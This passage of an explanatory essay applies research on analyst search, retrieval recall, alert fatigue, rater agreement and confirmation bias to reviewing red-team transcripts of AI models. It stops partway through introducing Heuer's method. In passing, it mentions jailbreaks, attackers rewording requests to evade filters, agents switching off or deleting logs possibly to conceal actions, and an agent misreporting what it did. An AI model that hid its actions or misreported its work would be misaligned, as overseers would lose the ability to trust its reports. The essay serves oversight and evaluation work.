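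Persistence is a good fit for the data on how much analysts read. The slowest of the quick analysts finished 24 minutes before the fastest of the persistent ones. But the persistent group read three times as many reports, which should have yielded about three times as many good ones, and it found six times as many. Its members must also have chosen better, or been luckier, each time they opened a report. Some of that advantage arises because the researchers formed the groups afterward, according to who had relied on good reports. Finding a good report may also have made analysts persist, since a long, rich report gives them more to read and more leads to follow.

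The link to accuracy is weaker. Three of the eight analysts made inaccurate statements, and all three were in the quick group. Chance alone would put all three in the same group about one time in seven, which doesn't support the paper's claim that the difference is statistically significant. The fourth quick analyst opened no high-profit reports, finished in 27 minutes and made no mistakes. The study didn't assign analysts to read for longer, so it cannot establish that another 45 minutes would have corrected the other three briefings.

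The study tells us more about how the mistakes arose. One analyst assumed that insurance would cover the lost satellites. Payloads are usually insured, but this one was not. Another analyst repeated a wrong explanation of why the rocket had swivelled. He later opened a report that contradicted it, but he was reading about software testing by then and gave no sign of noticing. He also said that the satellites' scientific programme was finished, as one of its scientists had said just after the accident. Within seven months, the press was reporting that all four satellites would be rebuilt, but he had opened none of those stories.

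Checking each claim against a second independent source would probably catch the first two kinds of mistake, but it would not catch the third, because two old sources can contain the same outdated claim. In red-team review, an analyst who reads the first week's runs but not the reruns after a fix could report a weakness that no longer exists.

These findings apply to some kinds of transcript review better than others. The analysts were reading journalists' accounts, which already contained explanations, so much of their skill went into judging sources. A reviewer who works from judge verdicts and automatic summaries is in a similar position. A reviewer who reads the raw prompts and tool calls has to interpret more, but inherits fewer errors from other people's or systems' interpretations.

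### Lawyers who found a fifth and believed they had three quarters

In *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, Blair and Maron (1985) measured how wrong searchers can be about their own recall. Two lawyers defending a company in a large lawsuit wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals who knew the case turned these into searches of just under 40,000 documents in an IBM search system. The lawyers read the results and sent the paralegals back to search again as often as they liked. A search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that it had found more than 75% of the relevant documents.

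Average recall over the 40 requests that Blair and Maron scored was 20%. Average precision was 79%.

To estimate recall, the researchers had to find relevant documents that the searches had missed. For most requests, fewer than 2% of the documents in the database were relevant, so a random sample of the whole database would have had to be enormous. Instead, they sampled from parts where they expected to find many relevant documents, and had the lawyers judge the samples without knowing where they came from. They didn't count relevant documents outside those parts, so the true recall could have been even lower than their estimate. The whole exercise took six months and cost almost half a million dollars.

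The searches failed mainly because people describe the same thing in different words. The lawyers wanted everything about a certain accident. Critics of the company called it an accident, but the people involved wrote of an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty", and the minutes of one meeting began with a remark that everyone knew why they were there. For another request, the paralegals had used three key terms, and Blair and Maron found 26 more that led to relevant documents. They spent 40 hours tracing one device through five names, and stopped only because they ran out of time.

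Narrowing made matters worse. A search finds a relevant document only if the searcher thinks of a word and the document contains it. If the chances of these are 0.6 and 0.7, the search succeeds with probability

0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42

If the results are too numerous and the searcher requires a second word as well, with chances of 0.5 and 0.6, the probability falls to

0.42 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.126

With five required words and a chance of 0.5 at every step, the overall chance is about one in a thousand. This calculation assumes that the words occur independently. Words on the same subject tend to occur together, so real searches should do better, but each added requirement can still only remove documents. One of the Ariane analysts made this mistake by requiring both a word for destruction or explosion and a word beginning with "fail".

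The lawyers had no reason to suspect a problem, because about four fifths of the documents they received were relevant and they never saw the relevant ones that the searches missed. Their judgement was also sound, since their ratings hardly changed when Blair and Maron gave them the same documents more than once without telling them. Almost all the missed documents were therefore lost before they reached a lawyer. When the lawyers ran the searches themselves on five requests, average recall rose from 10.7% to 15.2%, which was not a statistically significant gain.

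The study covers one lawsuit and one keyword system from the 1980s, so its 20% figure is not an estimate for modern scanners. A language model can recognise an accident even when the writer calls it a "difficulty". But the keyword scanner that Dubois and colleagues first tried for finding refusals had the same weakness as the 1980s system, and attackers in red-team transcripts also deliberately reword requests to get past filters. People overestimated recall for a more general reason, which is that they judged the search by its precision, the only measure they could see.

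### Missing rare things in plain sight

The analysts and lawyers mostly missed documents they had never opened. People also overlook things directly in front of them, and more often when those things are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) traces it to a 2005 laboratory study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues.

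In experiments of this kind, people look at a series of images and say whether each contains a target, while researchers vary how many images contain one. Untrained observers can miss 40% or more of the targets when these appear in 10% of images or fewer, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. When targets are rare, observers usually make fewer false alarms as well as fewer correct detections. Cox takes this as a sign that they demand stronger evidence before saying yes and give up sooner on images where they have found nothing.

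The effect also appears among security staff. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues with newly trained airport screeners, who searched x-rays of five sets of bags for guns, knives and bombs. Threats were rare in every set except the fourth. The screeners did better on the fourth set, and the improvement lasted into the fifth. Practice may explain part of that lasting improvement, since the set with more threats came so late.

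The pattern also appears with far rarer targets in a baggage-screening game. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The more frequent and rarer items were different objects, so some of the gap may reflect how easy each was to recognise.

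In two other experiments, the effect shrank or did not appear. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, let observers correct their last response, and most of the extra misses went away. The observers had often seen the target but answered too quickly. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* describes an experiment in which even novices did not miss rare lesions more often than common ones. The paper suggests that the task may have been too easy for the effect to show.

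Hasty answers cannot explain every missed rare target. In some experiments, people look for a common target and a rare one at the same time, so carelessness or early quitting should affect both equally, but they miss the rare one more often. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* found the same pattern when targets arrived in a continuous stream, and people were also slower to respond to the rare targets they did find.

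These experiments used images that people scan in seconds, while a transcript can take minutes to read. The mixed-target result is still the most relevant to red-team review because it applies even when problems are common overall. A reviewer might have a queue where a third of the transcripts are successful jailbreaks and one in a thousand shows an agent switching off a log. If the effect carries over to reading, finding jailbreaks often will not keep the reviewer alert to the switched-off log.

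*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slower responses and a second searcher. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and they also raised false alarms. Fleck and Mitroff's result suggests an easier measure. If reviewers close transcripts with a single keystroke, the software should let them undo it.

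### What "99% false positives" means

Analysts in a security operations centre work through a queue of automatic alerts about possible attacks on an organisation's computers and networks, which makes their job the nearest established equivalent to reading flagged transcripts. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 people who work in such centres and interviewed 21 from seven centres, mostly in Britain.

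The 99% in the paper's title comes from one lead analyst, who said of the centre's alarms that "99% of the alarms we generate are false positives". This is a personal estimate of the share of alarms that did not matter, which corresponds to a precision of 1%. It does not measure recall or how often harmless activity sets off an alarm. In the survey, one respondent also put real threats at one alert in 100, but another said that 50 in 200 were legitimate.

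Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that most of these alarms were benign triggers, where the tool correctly detects what its rule describes but the activity has a legitimate explanation. For example, a rule may detect an outdated version of Java that the company has knowingly kept. The figure therefore does not mean that the tools were wrong 99% of the time. A false alarm, by contrast, is a mistake by the tool. One customer sold a piece of furniture whose product name contained "drop table", which is also a database command that attackers use, so every sale set off an alarm.

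A better detector would remove the furniture alarms but not the Java ones. An analyst has to know the organisation to dismiss a benign trigger. One team spent time on a large amount of unfamiliar network traffic before learning that colleagues had installed a new security tool without telling anyone. Another had been misled by a customer's network that went quiet on Fridays because the staff kept different working hours.

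Red-team reviewers run into the same situation when an agent sends a "confidential" file that the scenario authorised it to share, or when a model gives chemistry advice that matches a rule but appears in any school textbook. If a team counts these cases as judge errors, it may retrain the judge when the reviewers needed better notes on the scenarios.

### Alert volume and alert fatigue

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) replaced such estimates with counts from 115 million network alerts. The alerts were recorded from 2018 to 2022 at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, an Illinois research facility with a nine-person security team. They averaged about 134,000 a day in the first part of that period and about 25,000 in the second, after changes to the rules. A program handled 45% of those 25,000, which left nearly 14,000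 a day for people, or around 1,500 for each member of the team.

They then sorted the 14.4 million alerts from the second part by cause.

| Cause of alert | Share |
|---|---|
| Benign triggers | 48.9% |
| Attempted attacks that failed | 27.4% |
| Unknown | 23.7% |
| Successful attacks | 0.01% |

The 1,114 alerts in the last row came from only three attacks, and a single break-in through a badly configured database produced 1,101 of them. Without that break-in, 13 alerts in 14.4 million came from a known successful attack, or about one in 1.1 million. The unknown group could also contain attacks that nobody recognised.

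The database break-in was noisy, but people still took more than three hours to respond. The intruder got in at 3:42 a.m., and the first alert came two minutes later. An analyst recognised the attack and cut off the server at 7:11. About a month earlier, the same address had scanned the network on five separate days and set off five alerts, but they had not stood out.

Analysts can still catch an attack when alert volume is high, however. In one of the other two attacks, someone used an internal account to mine cryptocurrency, which raised a single alert on a day with almost 25,000. The team caught it because they had written a rule for that behaviour after an earlier incident. All three attacks also set off unusual combinations of alert types, which suggests that ranking alerts by rarity could help, though three cases examined in hindsight are too few to be sure.

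Reading the alerts more carefully would not have caught every attack. Yang and colleagues compared the alerts with 11 successful attacks over the four years and found that four had raised no relevant network alert. Account owners, or other people and tools, discovered those four. These attacks included thefts of small amounts of data and a few phishing emails sent from a stolen account, which looked like ordinary network use. The equivalent in red-team review is a transcript that no judge or scanner flags.

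People often blame missed attacks on alert fatigue. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) defines fatigue as occurring when at least one of three measures exceeds what the centre considers tolerable: the false-positive rate, the share of alerts that nobody investigates, or the drop in analysts' accuracy over a shift. The paper describes how analysts under this pressure suppress whole categories of alert, skim by severity and rely too heavily on the tool's score.

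The evidence for these three quantities is uneven. Yang and colleagues' counts come from real operations, but they cover one research facility with an unusually open network. Ndichu and colleagues base the drop in accuracy on analysts' perceptions, including those in Alahmadi's interviews, and cite no measurements. In Alahmadi's survey, 12 of the 20 respondents agreed that the number of alerts was overwhelming. This is good evidence of strain, but the survey did not test whether tired analysts close more alerts that point to real attacks.

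### Which of these conditions hold in red-team review?

Red-team collections differ most from these settings in how much of the material matters.

| Material | What counts as important | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Network alerts (Yang and colleagues) | Came from a known successful attack | 0.01% |
| Ariane reports (Patterson and colleagues) | Rated high-profit | 0.45% |
| Lawsuit documents (Blair and Maron) | Relevant to a given request | Under 2%, for most requests |
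| Chats in the injection contest | Submitted and scored as a success | 3.2% |
| Dreadnode's attacks on Llama Scout | Classed as a jailbreak | 59.5% |

The last two rows use automated scoring, and the units differ between rows, so the comparison is rough. But successful attacks were hundreds to thousands of times more common in the two red-team exercises than among the network alerts. Red-team reviewers should therefore see far fewer false alarms than security analysts do, and the simple form of the low-prevalence effect should be weak. The effect could reappear when the system being tested resists most attacks, or when reviewers check a random sample of ordinary use.

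A high base rate makes review tedious in a different way. Failed attacks make up a quarter of the queue in a security centre, whereas every transcript in a red-team exercise records an attempt. A reviewer who opens another near-copy of a known success is reading a true positive that changes nothing, like an analyst looking at another outdated copy of Java.

Unlike security analysts, red teams know when each attack took place and what it was meant to achieve, so a program can often check whether the agent sent the email or revealed the record. Recall on the intended failures should therefore be much better than in the lawsuit. This knowledge doesn't help with failures nobody intended, such as an agent that refuses to leak a file and then misreports what it did. To find those, reviewers have to guess, as the lawyers did, which words or actions would reveal the problem.

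The conditions in the Ariane study apply most directly to red-team review. Reviewers often work to a release date, reading transcripts that other people or programs produced on subjects outside their expertise, such as chemistry or law. They also choose which transcripts to open from short labels. A team can change some of this with little effort, for example by keeping a reviewer's history and layout when a new search begins. Deadlines are harder to move, and Patterson and colleagues doubted that reminders to search more widely would help much when analysts were under growing pressure to finish sooner.

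## What is lost when transcripts are turned into categories?

A failure can be lost even after a reviewer opens the right transcript. They may leave it out of their notes or file it under a heading that hides what was unusual about it. Red-team exercises rarely have a known correct answer for every step, so the best measurement of these losses comes from a detective puzzle.

### One terrorist plot, five groups of workers

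In *Dropping the Baton?* (Li, Manns and colleagues, 2019), 325 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers tried to solve a fictional terrorist plot adapted from a training exercise for intelligence analysts. They knew the attackers' names, the weapon and the time, and had to find the target, the New York Stock Exchange. They had 15 reports, most of them about 400 words long. Ten contained evidence mixed with noise, and five described similar but unrelated activity.

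The work passed through five steps based on Pirolli and Card's stages, with a different group at each. The first group rated the reports for relevance, and the second extracted facts as short sentences. The third tagged the facts with possible targets, which produced a profile of each location. The fourth rated the profiles, and the fifth wrote up the highest-rated one. In one version, each group worked from the previous group's output, while in another the researchers gave each group correct material. Comparing the two versions separates a group's own mistakes from those passed on by earlier groups.

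Three workers rated each report, and a majority vote decided whether to keep it. The workers kept seven of the ten relevant reports and two of the five irrelevant ones. They rejected two reports that mentioned the terrorists only by aliases, which a different report explained, and one that named a terrorist outright.

At the second step, one worker extracted facts from each report and another corrected the result. Together, the workers recovered only about half of the 19 key facts. In one report, a cigarette started a fire in a carpet shop, and firemen found cartons of explosives there. The workers recorded the cigarette and left out the explosives. Li and colleagues suspected that people were stopping at the minimum of one fact, so they hired 38 more workers and required at least two facts from each. Most of the new workers supplied exactly two, and the overall quality did not improve. Li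 and colleagues concluded that extraction was the hardest step, at least for long and difficult documents.

Multiplying the two results gives a rough idea of how losses build up:

0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35

Li and colleagues seem to have counted the extracted facts against all 19, including those in the three rejected reports. If so, about half of the facts survived both document selection and fact extraction. Multiplying the 70% of relevant documents kept by the 50% of facts extracted gives 35%, which probably understates how much survived because it counts the first loss twice. Multiplying also assumes that the first step doesn't affect how well people do the second, but workers who received seven relevant reports extracted more of the key facts than those who received all ten.

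The percentage also gives every fact equal weight. The three rejected reports included the one about the Stock Exchange. Without it, the later groups could not have named the target even if they had made no mistakes of their own.

### How errors travelled

Li and colleagues call a mistake "inherited" when a later group repeats it or lacks information because of it. One worker wrote that a terrorist would pick up a carpet. The man actually owned the carpet shop, and the "carpet" was the explosives. The final account repeated the mistake, as did three of the four other accounts the researchers commissioned from the same material.

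Errors compound when people build something new on bad input. The third group created eight location profiles, three of them from irrelevant material. The fourth group then chose an apartment in Queens that two of the terrorists had listed under their aliases. The fifth group linked relevant facts to irrelevant ones because their dates were close, although every report came from the same few weeks.

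Some errors also disappeared by luck, which the researchers call "accidental cures." The third group dropped some irrelevant facts because it could not connect them to anything known about the attack. The fourth rated an irrelevant profile as unlikely, and the fifth left two irrelevant facts out of its account.

Most of these fixes removed wrong material, and replacing missing material was harder. Some workers sensibly guessed that the target was near the carpet shop in New Jersey, but nobody could name the Stock Exchange. The final step lost little by itself. The writers included all six of the most important facts when they had a correct profile, but only one when they had the crowd's profile. Most of the workers trusted what they received. If transcript review works the same way, reviewers will have several chances to catch a false alarm that gets into the notes, but no chance to catch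 a tool call that nobody copied out unless someone returns to the transcript.

The researchers also varied how much each person saw.

| Items per task | Relevant reports kept (of 10) | Statements extracted | Relevant reports then ignored entirely | Target chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 7 | 16 | 0 | Apartment in Queens |
| Three | 9 | 12 | 3 | New York State |
| All | 10 | 7 | 5 | Springfield, Virginia |

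Seeing more reports together helped people recognise relevant ones, because one report could explain the aliases in another. But it made extraction worse, because people with more to read wrote down less of it. A red team could group related transcripts when choosing what to read, then have people extract evidence from them one at a time. The evidence in the bottom row is weak, because only three people rated all the reports and only two extracted facts from them.

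The workers were untrained, earned $7.25 an hour, and worked on a single puzzle. Professional reviewers would probably extract far more than half of the key facts, but they would face the same difficulty with aliases if an attack was spread over several sessions and each reviewer saw only one.

### Can language models do the extraction?

In *What to Make Sense of in the Era of LLM?*, Li, Bonepalli and Mohanty (2026) tried the task on GPT-4, a model released in 2023. They gave it ten documents about a fictional terrorist plot and compared its output with earlier crowd results. When GPT-4 handled the whole task at once, it covered ten of the 15 hypotheses in the answer key, while the crowd covered four. But it covered only six facts, all incompletely, while the crowd covered 17. When it worked step by step, it covered nine facts and three hypotheses.

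The comparison is rough, even as a historical one. The whole-task prompt produced no list of facts, so the researchers counted facts mentioned in passing. The crowd's 17 facts are also hard to reconcile with the "around half" of 19 reported in 2019.

*Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, with newer models and records of AI agents at work. The researchers automated grounded theory, a social science method that builds categories from the data instead of starting with a list. One model labels incidents in each run, attaching a short quotation and its location. Another groups the labels into categories, and a third merges these into a running codebook. The process stops when new batches add almost no categories, a point known as saturation.

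On three sets of tasks, the resulting categories covered about 74% to 91% of the failure types identified by human experts. Coverage of individual cases varied more. The experts had also explained what went wrong in each run, and the categories matched 82% of these explanations for household tasks and 88% for online shopping, but only 58% for GAIA, a set of research-style questions. A list can therefore include most kinds of failure and still leave out many of the actual failures. Another model, GPT-5, was used to judge what counted as a match.

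The automated codebook also exposed gaps in the experts' list. On GAIA, some agents announced a change of plan and never carried it out. None of the experts' categories fit this failure, because each covered either planning or execution. On the shopping tasks, the experts had used "inefficient plan" for several problems that would need different fixes.

Saturation is a poor guide to rare failures. If a failure occurs in one run in 1,000, a sample of 200 runs has only an 18% chance of including it, so the categories can stop changing before it appears. The software also merges a new category into an existing one whenever it finds a compatible match. Merging keeps the codebook short, but it could absorb an unusual failure that deserved its own entry.

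### How often do people agree on harm?

After extracting a passage, a reviewer has to decide whether it shows a real problem. The dataset Anthropic released with *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) provides an early measure of how consistently people make this judgment. It contains 38,961 attacks on chatbots by 324 paid participants, who rated their own success from 0 to 4. For 1,000 of the attacks, three other people also rated the attacker's success on the same scale.

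Raw agreement, like overall accuracy, is misleading when problems are rare. Suppose two reviewers each flag 30 of 1,000 transcripts, but only 15 of these are the same. They give the same verdict on 97% of the transcripts, although they agree on only half of their flags. Researchers therefore often report kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

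If two people each flagged 3% of transcripts at random, they would agree about 94.2% of the time. Kappa adjusts for this, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. These reviewers agreed 97% of the time, so their kappa is (0.97 − 0.942) / (1 − 0.942), or about 0.48.

Kappa was 0.32 for Anthropic's attackers and reviewers together. Some of the disagreement came from the five-point scale, since this version of kappa counts a 3 and a 4 as complete disagreement. Reducing the ratings to success or failure raised kappa to 0.49, and leaving out the attackers' own ratings raised it to 0.55. Ganguli and colleagues describe the agreement as poor to fair. They had left "harmful" undefined on purpose, and some attacks, such as requests for bomb-making instructions, required expertise the raters may have lacked.

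The reviewers also sorted the attacks using 20 topic tags. Many ended up under "Other", even though the team drew on the dataset's 100 most harmful conversations to write the list. Russell and colleagues called such cases residue.

Agreement among raters still varies widely in studies from 2026. Raters in *DisaBench* (2026) judged whether models' replies contained disability-related harms. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), they rated borderline prompts chosen because a safety classifier had got them wrong. *SafeTutors* (2026) covers risks in AI tutoring. *HarmThoughts* (2026) covers harmful behaviour in models' written reasoning, and its annotators, who had passed a screening test, labelled single sentences using a fixed list of categories.

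| Study | What people judged | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| *DisaBench* | Whether a reply was harmful | 0.31 on average (0.10 to 0.72) |
| Ganguli and colleagues | Whether an attack succeeded, reviewers only | 0.55 |
| *Paved with True Intents* | Whether a borderline prompt was harmful | 0.55 |
| *SafeTutors* | Tutoring risks in longer conversations, crowd raters | 0.64 to 0.67 |
| *SafeTutors* | Tutoring risks in single exchanges, crowd raters | 0.68 to 0.73 |
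| *HarmThoughts* | Type of behaviour in one sentence | 0.74 and 0.80 (two groups) |

Agreement is higher in studies with short items, firm definitions and trained raters, but the studies differ in too many ways to isolate a cause. Red-team transcripts are often long and the harm in them is debatable, so reviewers without a detailed guide will probably agree less often than the raters in the lower rows did.

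Reviewers also find it easier to agree that something went wrong than to agree on why. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), two researchers labelled 100 cases in which a coding agent had acted against a developer's wishes. They chose the same label 78% of the time overall, but only 71% for the severity of the damage and 65% for the cause, and a list of findings relies heavily on both.

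Leaving out disputed cases can bias the results. In *DisaBench*, two raters agreed on 382 replies and judged 17.5% of them harmful. A fifth rater settled the 143 disputes and judged 57 of them (40%) harmful, which raised the overall rate to 23.6%. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) also found successful attacks concentrated among disputed replies when they scored 1,040 replies with eight automated methods. The methods disagreed on only 112 replies, but these included 39 of the 48 that a human annotator had labelled as successful attacks. Disputed transcripts are therefore a good use of reviewers' time.

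Many teams take their definition of harm from earlier work. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, five developed their own definition and 23 gave none. Most of the others relied on earlier work or left the definition to the scoring model. An inherited list of harms reflects its authors' choices. For example, one researcher interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues had built a dataset about stigmas and kept only those that seemed reasonable to his team and to people living in the US.

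A written standard can settle some hard cases in advance. Wan and colleagues' annotator counted instructions for weapons or hacking as harmful even if the steps would not work, but counted fake news only if it could plausibly cause harm. Another team might reasonably choose a different standard, but its reviewers would still apply the same rule to fictional bomb instructions. Only one person applied this standard, so we can't tell from the study how consistently others would apply it.

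### Standards that change during review

Even a single reviewer may change standards partway through. Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine software practitioners think aloud as they graded a language model's output. The model had to extract up to three well-known names from each of 100 tweets. The participants worked out their criteria by grading, so the criteria changed as they went, which the researchers call criteria drift.

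Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and they reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two participants had required every extracted name to be a proper noun. After seeing how often the model broke this rule, they wanted to require it only of most names. One of them also twice gave a bad grade to an output they considered acceptable, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

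Some drift is simply learning, as when the team that checked for refusals in the hacking puzzles widened its definition of "indirect refusal", a change it recorded. Drift does more damage when nobody records it, or when reviewers loosen a standard because they have grown used to a failure. Suppose a reviewer grades one version of a model in January and its successor in March, but stops counting partial compliance as a failure in between. The new version will look safer even if it behaves identically. Mixing transcripts from both versions and hiding which is which would prevent this.

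Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria would ever settle completely, because the criteria depend on the outputs people happen to see. Their sessions allowed only 40 minutes for grading, too short to test this, and they did not count how many grades would have changed. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also reports drift, and raises the possibility that people were reacting to particular outputs instead of discovering what they valued. A red team could check for drift by having reviewers regrade some early transcripts at the end, without seeing their first grades.

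### When thousands of crashes are nine bugs

Before anyone can count failures, they have to decide which ones are the same. Software testers have studied this problem through fuzzing, which means feeding a program many generated inputs until it crashes. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, Klees and colleagues (2018) collected 57,142 inputs that crashed an old version of cxxfilt, a small program. Developers had since fixed most of its bugs, so the researchers built 812 successive versions and ran every input on each. They attributed two crashes to the same bug if the same fix stopped both. Almost all the crashes came from nine bugs.

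Fuzzing tools group crashes by their symptoms because the fixes usually don't exist yet. One common method treats crashes as different if they followed new paths through the code. This method produced 57,044 distinct crashes, over 6,000 for every real bug. Another compares the last few functions the program had called. It produced 595 groups, or 66 for every bug.

More dangerously, the second method also put crashes from different bugs in the same group. This happened in about 16% of its groups, so a tester who kept one example from each group could have discarded a real bug. One bug had only two crashing inputs, and both fell into groups shared with other bugs. Three of the nine bugs caused 98% of all the crashes, and a random sample of 100 crashes would have had about a 1 in 290 chance of including either of those two inputs. *FirmReBugger* (2026) describes the same two problems in testing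 device software, so better tools have not removed them.

Red-team transcripts contain similar repetition. Some of Anthropic's attackers reused a template that asked for an insulting term for a group, starting with a given letter, and changed only the group and the letter. Counting the template that succeeded 63 times in the injection contest as 63 findings would exaggerate the number of weaknesses, but counting it as one would hide how many scenarios it worked in. A report can avoid both errors by listing one finding with the number of attacks and scenarios behind it.

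It is harder to tell whether two attacks share a cause when the target is a language model than when it is a program such as cxxfilt. A software fix may change one line, but further training can alter many behaviours at once, so two attacks that stop working after the same round of training may still have different causes. Checking whether one fix stops both attacks is more informative when the fix is narrow, such as removing an agent's permission to forward attachments. Until a team has such a fix, it should treat groups based on similar wording as provisional and read several attacks from each.

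### Links back to the transcript

A reviewer can discover that a label is wrong or too broad only by going back to what it describes. *Transect*, which UK AISI and Meridian Labs released in October 2026, makes this easier with source links. The software places model-written labels on a timeline beside recorded events, such as messages from the operator or the launch of a sub-agent (a helper the main agent delegates work to). It also stores the category definitions, prompts and individual answers behind each label.

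Its developers tried it on a run in which an agent had to produce a machine-learning paper. The main agent made 580 outputs and launched sub-agents 79 times. A model gave each output one main label from a list of research activities, and only two received "Hypothesising". This may mean that the agent seldom formed hypotheses. It could also result from the one-label rule, because an output that mostly fixes code but also proposes an idea counts only as debugging. The links let a reviewer read the relevant passages and judge which explanation is right.

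The developers ran the labelling model five times, and it gave the same activity label every time for 82% of the outputs. This measures consistency, not accuracy, because a model can repeat the same mistake five times. Nobody compared the labels with independent human ones. Labels for sub-agents come from their instructions, so a sub-agent that did something else would still carry the label of its assigned task. When the developers tried to classify why agents had read one another's files, 558 of the 922 cases remained unclear.

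The developers have not yet tested whether *Transect* helps reviewers find more problems. An older study of a similar idea is somewhat encouraging. In *CrowdTrace*, Li, Belghith and colleagues showed 19 people a crowd's attempt at a terrorist-plot puzzle like the one in the 2019 study, with links from each conclusion back through the facts to the original reports. The researchers had identified 26 important problems in the crowd's work. The participants spent an hour each and between them found all 26, but there was no comparison group working without the links.

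Participants noticed very different things. All 19 saw that a terrorist's alias was missing, but only one saw that a fact recorded earlier had dropped out of the final account. Three of the problems were irrelevant reports that the crowd had wrongly kept. The researchers considered these about equally hard to spot, but thirteen participants found the first, twelve the second and five the third. A team that relies on source links should therefore have more than one person follow them and assign someone to look for evidence left out of the final report.

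## Does confirmation bias distort the testing of explanations?

Once reviewers have found and labelled a failure, they still have to explain it. Suppose an agent finishes a task and deletes the log of what it did. It may have misread an instruction to tidy up its files. A fault in the test environment, such as a false warning that the disk was full, may have prompted the deletion. Or the agent may have been hiding something. A developer would reword the prompt in the first case, repair the environment in the second and investigate the model's training in the third, so a wrong explanation leads to the wrong fix.

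People often blame such mistakes on confirmation bias, a term that covers several habits. A reviewer who suspects an agent of concealment might read only the runs where it had something to hide (selective search), give too little weight to an error message that points to a faulty environment (selective weighting), or accept concealment because it fits, without considering other explanations (stopping early).

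Most of the evidence on these habits comes from intelligence analysts or volunteers doing similar work. *Predicting Serial Position Effects*, a chapter on how the order of evidence affects judgement, compares experiments with and without intelligence scenarios. It reports no compelling evidence that confirmation bias works differently in intelligence analysis, so some of the findings could plausibly apply to transcript review too.

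### How beliefs affect search and weighting

*Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) recounts the 1960 experiment in which Peter Wason introduced the idea of confirmation bias. Participants learned that the numbers 2-4-6 followed a rule, and tried to discover it by proposing other sequences. Those who thought the rule was "numbers that go up by two" tended to propose sequences such as 1-3-5. They were always told that these fit, because the real rule was any three ascending numbers. Proposing 1-2-10, which breaks their rule but fits the real one, would have exposed the mistake.

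Checking cases where a theory predicts a "yes" can be a sound way to test it. If a reviewer thinks the agent deletes logs to hide forbidden actions, checking runs with forbidden actions could refute the theory, since the logs may be intact. But to find out whether the agent also deletes logs after harmless work, the reviewer would have to search the harmless runs.

Researchers have measured selective search among working analysts less often than selective weighting. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, cite a 2008 experiment by Cook and Smallman in which naval personnel paid less attention to confirming evidence when the information was displayed graphically. That suggests a review tool's layout can affect what people look at.

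The evidence on how analysts weigh reports is more detailed. In a 1989 study that Cheikes and colleagues set out to replicate, pairs of US Army intelligence analysts judged which of three routes an enemy would use to attack. They then received 45 reports in three rounds. In each round, three reports supported one of the two likeliest routes, three supported the other and nine were neutral. Pairs tended to become more confident whichever route they had first chosen, though the balanced evidence gave them no reason to. They usually recognised contrary reports as contrary, but gave them less weight, treated them as neutral or sometimes suspected deception.

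Cheikes and colleagues ran their own experiment by email with 24 employees of a research company, 12 of whom had worked as intelligence analysts. (A journal version appeared in 2008 with Lehner as first author.) The participants considered three possible explanations for a 1989 explosion in a gun turret of the battleship USS *Iowa*: a crewman rammed the powder bags in too hard, static electricity ignited them, or the gun captain planted a device. They read 60 pieces of evidence in four rounds and, after each round, divided 100 points among the explanations. They also rated how strongly each piece supported or contradicted each explanation, from −2 to +2.

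The more points someone gave an explanation, the more favourably they tended to rate the next round's evidence for it, which suggests that their beliefs affected how they weighed the evidence. The correlation was 0.31, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so earlier beliefs accounted for about a tenth of the variation in later ratings.

The researchers judged in advance whether certain items supported or contradicted an explanation, and participants gave these items the opposite sign in only 14 of 984 ratings. Participants mostly shifted the strength of the evidence, for example by rating an item +2 for a favoured explanation when they might have rated similar evidence +1 for another. With the 14 reversals removed, the correlation for these items was 0.39. A red team that checks only whether reviewers agree that evidence supports or contradicts an explanation would miss this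 bias.

The statistical tests probably overstate how certain the result is, because they treat 216 data points from 24 people as independent. The correlation also doesn't prove that beliefs changed the ratings. An engineer who considers static electricity a common cause of explosions may have had the same good reason to give it more points and to rate the evidence for it more highly. Nobody has conclusively established what caused the explosion, so the researchers could not say whose ratings were right.

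The same experiment offers weaker evidence about whether people cling to their first answer. The researchers arranged the evidence so that the static electricity explanation looked weakest early and strongest by the end. After the last round, the ramming explanation still had the most points on average. But many participants disagreed with the researchers about how strong the later evidence was, so not switching may have been reasonable given how they read it.

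### Heuer's Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

The best-known remedy is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, from *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999), a collection of articles that CIA veteran Richards Heuer wrote for the agency between 1978 and 1986. In the chapter named after the method, he writes that most analysts pick the answer they suspect is right, check whether the evidence supports it, and look no further if it does. The weakness of this approach is that the same evidence may support other explanations equally well. The Ariane analysts did something similar when they checked reports against one another instead of comparing explanations.

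Heuer's method, usually shortened to ACH, has eight steps:

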